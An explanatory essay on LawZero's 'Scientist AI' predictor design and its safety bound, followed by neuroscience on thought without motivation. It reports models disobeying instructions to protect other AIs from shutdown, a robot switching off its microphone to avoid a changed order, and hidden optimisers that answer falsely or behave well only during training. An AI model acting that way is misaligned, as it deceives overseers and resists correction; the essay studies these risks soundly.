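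Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the probability of a run if the government guarantees deposits and the probability if it does nothing. Once a forecast specifies how people will react, their reaction can't change the probability. But *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that the predictor can still influence which action people take. Suppose the true probability of a run is 0.20 with a guarantee and 0.99 without one. Honest forecasts would lead the government to offer the guarantee, and the predictor's expected loss would be about 0.50. If the predictor falsely forecasts that a run is just as likely with a guarantee, the government may do nothing to save money. The false forecast then goes untested because there is no guarantee, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.056.

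*Joint Scoring Rules* addresses this problem by making predictors compete. Two predictors make forecasts, and each is scored on how much better it does than the other. Making the world easier to predict helps both equally, so this raises neither score. If one gives a deliberately false forecast about the guarantee, the other can report the true 0.20, and the first loses if the government acts on the accurate forecast. This works less well if both predictors make the same mistake, which is likely when they have learned from the same data.

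## The formal case for Scientist AI

Counterfactual oracles and competing predictors are both attempts to fix a reward that depends on live outcomes. LawZero wants Scientist AI to work without such a reward. Its predictor learns only from a fixed record of the past, and separate code determines how its answers are used.

The aim is to prevent *implicit agency*, which Bengio and colleagues define as goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may not be able to see in a system's answers. They trace it to both kinds of training used for current language models. A model that learns to continue human text may pick up human drives, such as the wish to survive, and reinforcement then strengthens whatever answers people approve of, including flattery. In a 2026 podcast interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio mentioned models that had disobeyed instructions to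 protect other AIs from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as reward-seeking, but the models could have learned it from human text, since people often protect others like themselves.

### A predictor that learns from a fixed record

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argued that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goals, and *affordances*, meaning ways to act on the world. Removing any one of them should prevent escape. They kept the intelligence, removed the goals, and limited the system's actions to reporting probabilities. The system also keeps no memory between questions, because an agent needs memory to keep track of what it is pursuing.

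The system is supposed to reason like a scientist who considers several theories without settling on one too early. Each theory starts with a *prior*, a probability that depends on how briefly the theory can be written down. Every extra bit of description halves the prior, so a theory that needs 10 more bits than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. A theory's *Bayesian posterior* is its prior multiplied by the probability it gives the observed data, scaled so that the posteriors of all the theories add up to 1.

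To answer a question, the system averages the theories' answers, giving more weight to the more probable theories. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well. One gives an action a 90% chance of causing harm and the other gives it 10%, so the average is 50%. Ordinary training could settle on the second theory alone and produce a system that confidently reports 10%.

Bengio and colleagues write the target in their 2026 paper as

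P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

P_0 is the prior and D_n is a fixed dataset of n records. The formula gives the probability of statement y if x and all the records are true. No computer could work this out exactly for everything people might ask, so a neural network called the Predictor, or Q, learns to approximate it. For harder questions, a second trained model called the Explainer generates relevant statements, such as the steps of a proof, and Q estimates the probability of each one. The system repeats this several times with different statements and averages the results.

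Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior and the data, not on the effects those answers will have. Such a predictor can still be wrong.

### "Someone claimed X" and "X is true"

Most training text comes from people who may be lying or mistaken. LawZero therefore plans to rewrite every training record in one of two forms. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems are stated as facts. Everything else is stated as a *communication act*, which records who said what, where and when. For example, a web page claiming that the Earth accelerates upwards becomes the true statement that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025.

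The two forms let people ask what is true instead of what somebody would say. Suppose a new drug has a 50% chance of being safe, and then the company that makes it announces that it is safe. The company would make this announcement with probability 0.95 if the drug were safe and 0.80 if it weren't. The announcement is therefore weak evidence, and raises the chance that the drug is safe only to about 54%. A language model that continued the company's press release would just call the drug safe.

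There may never be a record that settles whether the drug is safe. The designers therefore require the Explainer to include a claim's truth among the possible causes of someone making it. Q then has to assign a probability to "the drug is safe" whenever it explains the announcement. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the verified facts are there mainly to teach the system the factual form, so that people can use the same form to ask about politics or psychology.

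This is one of the weaker steps. In mathematics, "X is true" and "careful experts would say X" almost always agree. A system that had learned the second meaning would do well on the verified facts and then report expert opinion on subjects where the experts are wrong. Bengio and colleagues reply that the first meaning gives a simpler explanation, because a single fact can account for many people's statements, measurements and translations at once, but they present this as an assumption to test. In answer to a question after his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said the hardest part of the programme might be the risk that the meanings of such statements would drift, which he couldn't completely rule out.

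The labelling itself is also unfinished. The 2026 paper lists what a labelling program must do but doesn't supply one.

### What consequence invariance rules out

The informal rule is that training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause, or would be expected to cause, when people use them. This covers the training objective, the adjustments to the network, and the choice among saved versions of it. In the bank example, it sorts possible steps as follows:

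| Step | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|
| Fit a fixed record of past bank runs | Yes |
| Reward published forecasts that come true | No |
| Keep whichever of twenty predictors did best in public | No |
| Reward answers that users like | No |
| Penalise a predictor because a simulation shows its forecasts causing panic | No |
| Add last year's events to the record and train a new predictor | Yes |

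Preventing a panic, the aim in the fifth row, is a good one, but a predictor that training had selected for it would have a reason to skew its forecasts, and nobody could then rely on them. LawZero wants all choices about pursuing such aims to happen outside the predictor, where people can inspect them.

The last row allows something like the repeated refitting that could drift into permanent panic. Scientist AI has some protection against this, because its records can include which forecast the system published before each bank run. A new predictor could then learn that alarming forecasts cause runs, rather than that banks have become weaker. The rule doesn't stop a company from keeping the designs that pleased its customers and dropping the others, which over many product generations would also select designs for their effects.

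Bengio and colleagues also give an exact definition, which uses symmetry. Imagine a *shuffle*, σ, that swaps possible futures but leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Swapping heads and tails in a future toss of a fair coin is a simple case. Let σQ be the predictor that gives Q's answers with the futures swapped. A predictor Q, an objective J and a training process ν are consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle,

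Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

J(Q) = J(σQ)

ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.7 fails the first condition, because it gives tails only 0.3. An objective with a bonus for forecasts that bring about heads fails the second, because the bonus would disappear after the swap. The third condition applies to single training steps. If a step turns predictor A into predictor B with probability 0.2, it must also turn A's mirror image into B's mirror image with probability 0.2.

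Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior satisfies the first condition. For a partly trained predictor, whose errors will be lopsided, they require only that the objective and the training process treat mirror images alike.

In one of their examples, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the predictor forecasts a chance between 25% and 75% that the number will go up, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor with a goal could steer the number to 10 by forecasting 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. An invariant predictor can't do this because of the symmetry. If it forecasts 75% when the number is at 5, it must forecast 25% when the number is at −5, which pushes the number further from 10.

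It could still steer the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many suitable shuffles exist. The exact definition would protect less against a disaster if no one could describe an equally likely counterpart to it. They also leave open precisely how the symmetry relates to the informal rule.

### Treating a forecast as an action

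A fixed record removes the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts, but people will still ask about events that the answers affect. Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating the release of a forecast as an *intervention*, a change made to the world from outside. The code around the predictor doesn't simply ask how likely a bank run is. It asks how likely a run would be if the system published a particular figure, q. A forecast is consistent if

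q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where "do" marks the intervention. In the bank example, 0.05 and 0.99 are both consistent. Q never receives a score for a published forecast, so training gives it no reason to prefer 0.99, and the designers also block any training signal from the imagined effects of a forecast back into Q. The surrounding code chooses between the two figures by a written rule that people can audit. If the rule is to prefer the less harmful figure, it publishes 0.05.

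Sometimes no forecast is consistent with the risk that results from publishing it. Suppose a forecast above 0.5 prompts the government to rescue the bank, which cuts the chance of a run to 0.02, while any lower forecast leaves the chance at 0.80. Bengio and colleagues allow the code to pick the forecast with the smallest error in such cases. Here that is 0.50, which is off by 0.30. But publishing 0.50 leaves the chance of a run at 0.80, while a less accurate forecast of 0.51 would have prompted a rescue. The people who write the rule for choosing a forecast therefore have to specify when safety matters more than accuracy, since the predictor can't decide that for them.

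Before releasing an answer, the code also uses Q to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a harm that people have specified, compared with saying nothing. If the increase reaches a threshold, the code withholds the answer. Suppose a run has a probability of 0.10 without any forecast, or odds of 1 to 9. Publishing a forecast of 0.99 changes the odds to 99 to 1, which is 891 times as high, so the check blocks it. Publishing 0.05 roughly halves the odds, so the check allows it. This comparison assumes that silence is the cautious option, which would be wrong for an earthquake warning system.

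### The safety bound

Even if engineers follow all these rules, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The main theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the probability of this.

A predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it, even behind the harm check, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The *loss* measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. Imagine sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands, so that those in a band have about the same loss. The theorem then needs two numbers:

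- *R_shell* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the connections in the network have random strengths.
- *C_bad* is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction in any band, at any step.

The bound is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a billion, the bound is 1, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1.

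An example shows how the short proof works. Suppose 70% of training runs end in a low-loss band where 2 in 10 billion predictors were dangerous at the start, and 30% end in a band where 1 in a billion were. If training increases each fraction at most 1,000-fold, the chance of a dangerous result is at most 0.7 × 0.0000002 + 0.3 × 0.000001, or 0.00000044, which is below the theorem's limit of one in a million.

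The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from its definitions. It is useful only if the two numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either of them directly in practice. They also show a simpler result for the limit of unlimited computing power: if Q comes to match the posterior, and the posterior would be safe behind the harm check, then Q is safe too. The bound is for the imperfect predictors that training produces before that point, which include every real predictor.

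### Are dangerous predictors rare?

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio uses the board game Go to argue that predictors that trick people into disaster are rare. If only one move in a hundred is good enough, a player who moves at random has a 1% chance of making a good enough move each turn. The chance of doing so for a hundred turns in a row is 0.01<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>−200</sup>. Similarly, a predictor would have to give the specific wrong answers that lead to disaster many times in a row.

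Bengio and colleagues apply this to a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that serious harm to 100 users requires the predictor to pass 100 bad replies to each of them. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They note that this calculation is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

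The warning matters because a network uses the same connections to answer many questions. Suppose one predictor in a thousand has learned to treat a certain kind of manipulative remark as friendly. That predictor might make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason, and R_shell would be at least one in a thousand. With a C_bad of 1,000, the bound would again give no protection. Bengio and colleagues concede that their rarity estimate can fail if the harmful errors line up with changes to the network that barely affect its loss. They reply that a broad misunderstanding would usually conflict with the rest of what the predictor has learned and so raise its loss. That is plausible for a crude misunderstanding but less so for a subtle one.

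Using random networks as the starting point is also a problem. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers any harm that a randomly initialised network could achieve only by incredible luck. This is reassuring about the high-loss bands, where random networks give useless answers. But R_shell also covers the low-loss bands, and a random network that landed in one of those by chance would predict as well as a fully trained one. Nobody has ever seen such a network, so the intuition that random networks are harmless is a poor guide to how many of these would be dangerous.

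Finally, the argument covers only harms that need many wrong answers or very large errors. A single moderate misjudgement might let through a flaw hidden in important software.

### Does training favour them by accident?

Consequence invariance is supposed to keep C_bad small. Training adjusts a network according to quantities such as its errors and how quickly they change, none of which indicate whether a predictor is harmful. Training could therefore favour dangerous predictors only if danger happened to correlate with such quantities.

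Bengio and colleagues make this more precise with a second bound, for the fraction of dangerous predictors in a single band after training:

fraction ≤ exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ)

The last term, dΨ, represents how rare a harmful pattern of errors is among predictors in the band, where d is roughly the number of questions on which their answers can vary. N is the number of different patterns that would lead to the harm. K_μ allows for a starting distribution that already favours dangerous predictors, and K allows for training that accidentally favours them. If dΨ is 100, ln N is 20, K_μ is 5 and K is 30, the fraction is at most e<sup>−45</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup>. If K is 75 instead, the exponent is 0 and the bound is 1 again.

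They expect K to depend on the number of coordinated errors that a harm requires, which should be tiny compared with d. This would be convincing if the accidental connections were arbitrary, but some might not be. Training may tend to find compact solutions, and a general-purpose planner is a compact way of answering many questions. If training often produced planners, and some of them had goals that led them to misreport harm, K could be large even if no one had rewarded harm. Consequence invariance removes the most obvious way for training to produce an agent, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce one by other means.

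### Does the posterior recognise the hazard?

The theorem classifies predictors as dangerous using the posterior's probabilities. If nothing in the records points to a new chemical's toxicity, the posterior may assign a low probability to harm from releasing it. A predictor that also gives a low probability will then count as safe. Averaging over theories helps only if at least one plausible theory predicts the harm.

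A second difficulty is that small risks add up. Suppose the check passes every answer that raises the odds of a catastrophe by 1% or less. If 1,000 answers each raise the odds by 1%, the odds rise about 21,000-fold, and a one-in-a-million risk becomes a risk of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the posterior would be safe over a whole period of use. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers and leave the details to future work.

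The posterior might also give weight to a theory that contains an agent and that explains the past well but then makes misleading forecasts. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that specifying such an agent would make the theory longer, and so less probable from the start, and that the agent's planning would take computing time that an honest theory could use to improve its accuracy. This is a good argument against adding an agent to a theory that already works. It is weaker when the shortest explanation of the data involves an agent, as it often will for data about people. For that case, Bengio and colleagues answer that an honest posterior would predict harm from a harmful agent, so its forecasts would make the check stricter.

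### What the case leaves out

The argument covers only the risk that a predictor develops harmful aims of its own. Bengio and colleagues exclude people misusing honest answers and scattered mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also exclude questions written to trick the predictor, data chosen to steer it, groups of interacting predictors, and agents built on top of the predictor.

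These are large exclusions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent such a loss of control.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes the result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". Its claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety goes too far. Within the theory, moving closer to the posterior makes coordinated deception harder. But the harm check makes the system safer by withholding answers, some of which would have been accurate and useful, and a more accurate predictor is more useful to someone planning an attack.

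### A hidden optimiser inside the network

Like Hubinger's maze-runners, Q might pursue something other than its training objective. It might contain an optimiser that almost always answers honestly but gives false answers when they would serve its own goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound doesn't depend on what causes the false answers. A harmful inner optimiser has to produce the same rare pattern of errors as any other dangerous predictor, so R_shell already includes it.

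They also require a minimum share of training to go to questions about harm, so that errors on them raise the loss. How much they raise it depends on how selective the optimiser is. If 1% of training is about harm and the optimiser lies on one such question in 10,000, only one training question in a million is affected, and the loss hardly changes. The defence then rests almost entirely on rarity, but an optimiser is the kind of single cause that could coordinate thousands of errors. The reply is logically sound, but it restates the worry about hidden optimisers as one about the size of R_shell and C_bad, without reducing it.

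### Beliefs that the system can't put into words

A related problem is *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a system to report what it has worked out internally when its training data contains only what people said. In most networks, nobody knows where to find this knowledge. Scientist AI makes this easier because its hypotheses are ordinary sentences, and people can ask about any of them in the factual form. Its chains of reasoning also have to be coherent, since Q evaluates each step and the results affect the final probability.

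Bengio and colleagues say that this solves only part of the problem, because the network may hold beliefs that never become sentences. In his talk, Bengio argued that safety doesn't need a full solution, because people can trust the system's confident answers even if it doesn't tell them everything it knows. A harm check can treat "unknown" as a reason to refuse, so withheld knowledge would make it too strict rather than too lenient.

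The asymmetry is useful, but the guarantee behind it is weaker than it sounds. The formal result is that, with enough training, confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become vanishingly rare. The proof assumes that Q's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people actually ask, and a sceptic would mainly want to know whether practical training achieves this. The result also still allows rare exceptions, and a hidden optimiser would do its damage in those cases.

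### A system that reasons about itself

The 2025 plan described a system with no built-in awareness of its own situation. Critics objected that a powerful system that builds theories about the world will eventually build theories about itself. At the time, Bengio and colleagues suggested leaving the AI out of the questions it was asked, or telling it to assume that its answers had no effect. The 2026 design instead has the predictor represent its own place in the world, because it can't otherwise forecast the effects of publishing a figure.

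This makes the design more realistic, and it doesn't by itself create a goal, since a system can forecast the effect of its own report without preferring that effect. But a hidden optimiser, if there were one, could use that knowledge. The lack of memory between questions makes long schemes harder, though the 2025 paper notes that an agent could work out its situation from the wording of a question. The harm check may also supply a history of earlier questions, which restores some of that memory.

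In indirectly relevant research listed by LawZero, Fornasiere and colleagues blanked out part of language models' internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the models processed one sentence. They then asked the models which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion adjustable connections could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Engineers sometimes blank out activity in this way during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to recognise that it is being trained. A hidden optimiser that could do so might behave well only during training. However, the experiment used ordinary language models and didn't test Scientist AI or the assumptions behind the bound.

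### Turning the predictor into an agent

Some critics think the line between predictor and agent is too sharp. They argue that a program that only grades chess moves becomes a chess player once someone plays its highest-graded moves. Defenders answer that the grader would give the same grades whatever people did with them, whereas an agent would change its answers to achieve its goal. The defenders are right about the grader, but the grader and the person following it together still play to win, like Armstrong's oracle and its paperclip-making partner.

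LawZero intends to build such combinations. Bengio described to 80,000 Hours an agent that would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action was to achieve the user's goal and how likely it was to be safe. The danger is that a search for good actions also finds harmful ones that the safety check misses. If the check wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, and the agent considers a million harmful plans, about 100 will get through. Bengio proposes using one network for both the search and the check, and training it to avoid actions when its estimates of harm are uncertain. He expects similar guarantees for this version, but the 2026 theorem doesn't provide them.

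Critics also doubt that a system that never acts can learn what causes what, since the same correlations often fit several causal explanations. Scientist AI can learn from records of people's experiments and from the fact that causes come before effects. It could also work out which experiment would best decide between two theories and leave people to run it. This seems a good answer for sciences with plenty of experimental data. In other fields, Scientist AI may have to stay uncertain for longer than a system that runs its own experiments.

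### Evidence still to come

Bengio and colleagues propose several experiments to test these assumptions but don't report running any. Researchers could ask the same question in the factual form and the "someone claimed" form, and see whether the system distinguishes the two. They could also search for dangerous predictors among those whose loss falls within a narrow band, or check whether the measurements that guide training can be used to identify the dangerous ones.

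In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described two further plans. One is to train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion connections, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. The other is to retrain an existing large model with the new objective and data. The second plan is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee, since the theorem assumes a random starting point and an existing model may already have picked up human drives. LawZero has also found that most open models do worse on standard benchmarks after a little retraining on any data. Bengio suspects that they had been over-trained on those benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell whether making a model more honest reduces its ability.

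He hopes that good results will persuade companies or governments to spend the billions a full-scale version would need. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists at the time of the interview.

Experiments could more easily disprove the bound's assumptions than confirm them. Finding a single band full of dangerous predictors would show that R_shell is not small. But if researchers trained 1,000 predictors and found none dangerous, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are. To support a figure of one in a million the same way, they would have to train about three million predictors and recognise every dangerous one.

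## What brains show about thinking without motivation

Nobody has built a full-scale version of LawZero's predictor, but researchers can study brains to see how far thought depends on motivation. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins argues from anatomy that the thinking part of the brain has no motives of its own. Neurologists have also described patients who lost most of their motivation after a brain injury but could still reason when asked a question.

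### Hawkins's map

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. He thinks most of this learning happens in the neocortex, the brain's wrinkled outer layer, while hunger, fear and other drives come from older parts of the brain. He compares the neocortex's model to a map, which people can use for good or bad purposes but which has no goals of its own.

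He gives the example of a hungry person whose neocortex works out that there is food in two places, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The neocortex has no preference between them. The older parts of the brain associate tigers with danger and release chemicals that discourage the second plan. In the scoring formula, the neocortex supplies P(o | a) and the older parts supply U(o). A machine that copied only the neocortex would have no U unless its designers deliberately added one.

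Hawkins's evidence is mainly about how the neocortex learns. Its circuits look much alike in the areas for vision, touch and language. It also expanded greatly within a few million years, which is probably too little time for evolution to invent many new abilities but enough to make more copies of one circuit. In blind people, the visual area takes on other functions. This suggests that the neocortex has a general-purpose method of learning, though not all neuroscientists accept that. The evidence doesn't show that the method would work without signals from the rest of the brain, because no neocortex has ever learned without them.

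Hawkins accepts that useful machines will need some motives, since robots sent to build on Mars would be no use if they sat idle. But he expects designers to choose sensible motives and add safeguards, as carmakers add automatic brakes. He thinks a disaster would require two unlikely conditions: the machine would have to accept its first instruction and ignore all later ones, and it would have to control enough of the world's resources to prevent anyone from stopping it.

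### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, agrees with Hawkins that the neocortex has no motives of its own, but doesn't think this makes intelligent machines safe. He divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, the cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. Like an untrained neural network, it produces useless output at first and improves with experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It is mostly innate and sends rewards and other signals to the learning subsystem. People and squirrels may learn in similar ways, but a squirrel's brain rewards it for burying nuts, while a person's rewards social success.

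Byrnes doesn't think it matters much whether a cortex alone would be safe, because nobody plans to build only a cortex. Hawkins's Mars robots also need a steering part, and somebody has to decide what it rewards. If this part understood the world, it would be an intelligent machine that needed motives of its own, so Byrnes expects it to be a fairly simple program that has no concept of lubricant. It would have to learn to reward the robot's thoughts about lubricant, since lubricant helps to make an oxygen machine, which helps to build the colony.

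This could go wrong if the programmed reward differs from what people want. Byrnes imagines an AI chief executive whose only reward is a higher share price, and which eventually hacks the stock exchange. The approvals that the steering part learns could also drift from the programmed reward. Byrnes finds a human example in Hawkins's book, which has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. If Hawkins can plan to defeat the drives evolution gave him, a machine might do the same to those its designers gave it.

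Byrnes also thinks Hawkins's plan contradicts Hawkins's own theory. If the neocortex has no motives, the wish to overcome one's instincts must come from somewhere else. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, including those for friendship and justice, ultimately come from the steering subsystem. He points out that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and social behaviour, and others that control aggression. He also gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement. If its programmers set every reward to zero, he writes, it would act at random forever and never start "fighting for justice".

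These arguments support the idea that modelling the world doesn't produce motives by itself. Hawkins and Byrnes disagree mainly about what happens once designers add motives. Hawkins finds it hard to see why anyone would build a machine that ignored its second instruction. Byrnes answers with Russell's example of a robot told to fetch coffee. If its owner is about to ask for tea instead, the robot has a reason to switch off its microphone, even if nobody designed it to ignore the second instruction. Omohundro similarly argued that machines would resist new goals. Byrnes acknowledges that designers would try to give the robot a more sensible goal, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

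He doesn't think a machine would need human moral feelings to be intelligent. He has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths who understood the world, themselves, language and science, and could make elaborate plans, but were not moved by ethics. This evidence is informal, but it counts against Railton's suggestion that moral and non-moral learning depend on each other.

### Why thinking might need reward

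Around 2019, Byrnes was enthusiastic for a month or two about building AI tools by training them only to predict, with no reward, and he wrote in defence of the idea. He changed his mind mainly because he no longer expected a system without rewards to be competent enough to help much with hard problems such as AI alignment. He also came to think that the approach offered weaker safety guarantees than he had supposed, and that people wouldn't be satisfied with tools because they want robots that do their work. He thought it would be hard to persuade everyone to stop at tools without solid proof that agents would be catastrophic.

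He thinks people have each thought partly because they expect it to be more rewarding than the alternatives. In his account, the neocortex contains many small predictive models, which gain influence when their predictions are correct and also when they lead to reward. Without reward, the brain would have no good way to choose among self-fulfilling predictions, such as "I will move my arm," which comes true if the brain acts on it. Predictions about one's own thinking can also be self-fulfilling.

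Suppose a mathematician is stuck on a proof. Her brain could predict that she will try a smaller case or that she will reread the last line. Whichever prediction she follows comes true, so training for accuracy alone can't favour either. But if trying a smaller case leads to a proof 30% of the time and rereading only 5%, reward will strengthen the first habit. Byrnes thinks this is how people learn to break problems into parts and when to give up on an idea. He grants that a system trained only to predict can produce the kind of answers that come to mind immediately, but he is unsure whether it could also solve hard problems. He doesn't want to discourage others from trying.

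The argument shows that a good thinker has to rank its possible next thoughts, but not that it has to rank states of the world. A predictor could learn from records of other mathematicians' work that trying a smaller case leads to a proof more often than rereading does. This would be an ordinary forecast, not a self-fulfilling one. A separate program could then choose the line of thought with the better forecast. That program would have an objective, but a narrow one, and its options would all be thoughts. But few existing records show people's unsuccessful thoughts in much detail, and developers now use reinforcement to teach language models to reason.

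Byrnes also expects a learner to need curiosity at first. An experienced machine that wants to invent a better solar cell can look for new information because doing so has helped before, but a beginner hasn't learned that yet. The beginner might also need a drive to attend to people or technology, or it could spend all its time finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. This objection is stronger for a machine that explores for itself than for one that learns from a fixed record, because the people who choose the record have already decided much of what deserves attention.

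### How good is the anatomical evidence?

The distinction between an "old" and a "new" brain resembles the *triune brain* theory, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory wrongly held that evolution added the brain's parts in three layers, first a reptilian brain, then a limbic system for emotion, and finally the neocortex. The earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three about half a billion years ago, and the neocortex is closely related to the pallium in birds and reptiles. The human cerebellum and thalamus, which Hawkins would count as old, also grew much larger than those of chimpanzees.

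Byrnes rejects the triune theory too, and he divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch, not by how old it is. The parts he thinks learn from scratch mostly overlap with the telencephalon, which he notes makes up 87% of the human brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's, 45% of a crocodile's and 22% of a frog's. He also argues that his theory explains why mammals have two visual systems. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. Genes can't connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because they can't specify in advance which of its cells will learn to represent birds. The reaction therefore needs a second visual system that works from birth.

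A researcher who proposed a related theory in 2016 adds, in an essay in the magazine Asterisk, that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put many specific instructions there and left the cortex to learn. The researcher also cites songbirds, whose dopamine cells respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird, but calls the theory "far from validated in its details". In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes writes that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, because they think evolution equipped it with specialised abilities.

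Even if Byrnes is right about the anatomy, it shows only where the brain's motives come from. If one part supplies rewards and another learns from them, that fits equally well with Byrnes's view that thinking depends on reward and with Hawkins's view that motives are optional. Brain injuries are more informative because they can leave one part working when another has failed.

### Patients who think when asked

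The most relevant patients have *auto-activation deficit* (also called athymhormia or loss of psychic self-activation). They do very little unless someone prompts them. Medical Xpress (2013) reported on 13 patients who could sit silent and idle for hours and often said their minds were blank. When prompted, they could often do maths, sing a song or recall memories.

The most detailed case in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) is a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. Small strokes had damaged the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of his brain. For more than seven years afterwards, he would sit motionless in front of his neurologist until asked a question, and then he usually gave a short, appropriate answer. When asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been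 thinking of nothing. He wasn't sad or anxious. His memory and concentration were normal, and his general intellectual level was high.

Habib also describes a 19-year-old woman with the condition whose parents left her on a bench in a Corsican village one morning to rest. They found her in the same place after sunset. Another time, she lay down under a beach umbrella and got badly sunburnt because she didn't move to stay in its shade.

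Such cases are unusual. Bhatia and Marsden reviewed 240 published cases of damage to the basal ganglia in *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia in man* (1994). Only 13% of the patients had lost initiative, spontaneous thought and emotional responses, although 28% of those with damage to the caudate nucleus had. The effect probably depends on which connections an injury breaks and whether it breaks them on both sides of the brain.

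The cases are good evidence that a brain can answer questions with very little motivation of its own. They also make it less plausible that an intelligent mind with nothing to do must start forming plans. But the professor hadn't lost every motive. He told his neurologist, "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm." A sense of duty may have been enough to make him answer questions and occasionally teach.

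The minds of such patients are not always idle. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues describe eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual function. Some had compulsions, a few of which were very elaborate. An earlier patient of Laplane's felt that he had to keep counting until he reached a multiple of nine. Damage to the usual sources of motivation can therefore leave strange motives in place, or perhaps produce them.

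### Does losing drive make thinking worse?

The professor did badly on one test, the Wisconsin card sorting test. The person taking it has to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and is told only whether each choice was right. The professor hadn't found the first rule after 50 attempts. A retired police officer with similar brain damage also did worse than normal, but better than the professor. To do well, a person has to try an idea, notice that it has failed and try another. Byrnes believes that reward teaches this part of thinking.

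Loss of drive and poor test results can occur separately, so the first may not have caused the second here, which weakens this evidence for Byrnes. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed LD, a 26-year-old man who lost almost all initiative after a heroin overdose stopped his heart. Between 15 and 36 months after the overdose, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%, and he began to choose films and go shopping. His ability to find and follow rules hardly improved, and he still had trouble planning anything complicated. In one sorting test, he correctly named two rules at 15 months and three at 36 months, while healthy people name about 14.

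Habib reports the opposite recovery in a 58-year-old travelling salesman. Two small strokes in the thalamus left him without initiative and with poor memory and abstract reasoning. His memory and reasoning gradually recovered over a year, but his drive didn't. Riveros and colleagues also cite a patient who lost drive but had no trouble planning or switching between rules, and another who had such trouble but kept his drive. It therefore seems likely that the professor's strokes damaged two neighbouring systems, and that his lack of drive was not the only reason he failed the card test. LD's injury was too widespread for his case alone to establish this, but all four cases suggest it.

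Researchers also disagree about why these patients' minds go blank. Laplane thought that the basal ganglia activate the frontal cortex in a general way, so damage to them reduces that activation. Habib argues that the basal ganglia belong to a specific motivational system that turns emotion into action. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* summarises Levy and Dubois's theory that the damage weakens a signal that helps the brain select thoughts as well as actions. Byrnes's argument fits this last theory best. If Laplane is right, the blankness shows that thinking needs activation, but not that it needs reward.

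Some evidence suggests that thinking and physical work depend on the same motivation. *Both mental and physical effort rise from deep sub-cortical structures* (Bownds, 2012) describes research by Schmidt and colleagues showing that one system in the basal ganglia supports both kinds of effort. A machine doesn't get tired as people do, so it may not need a reward to keep working on a problem. But it still needs a way to determine how much computing time a problem is worth.

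### Valuing a reward without working for it

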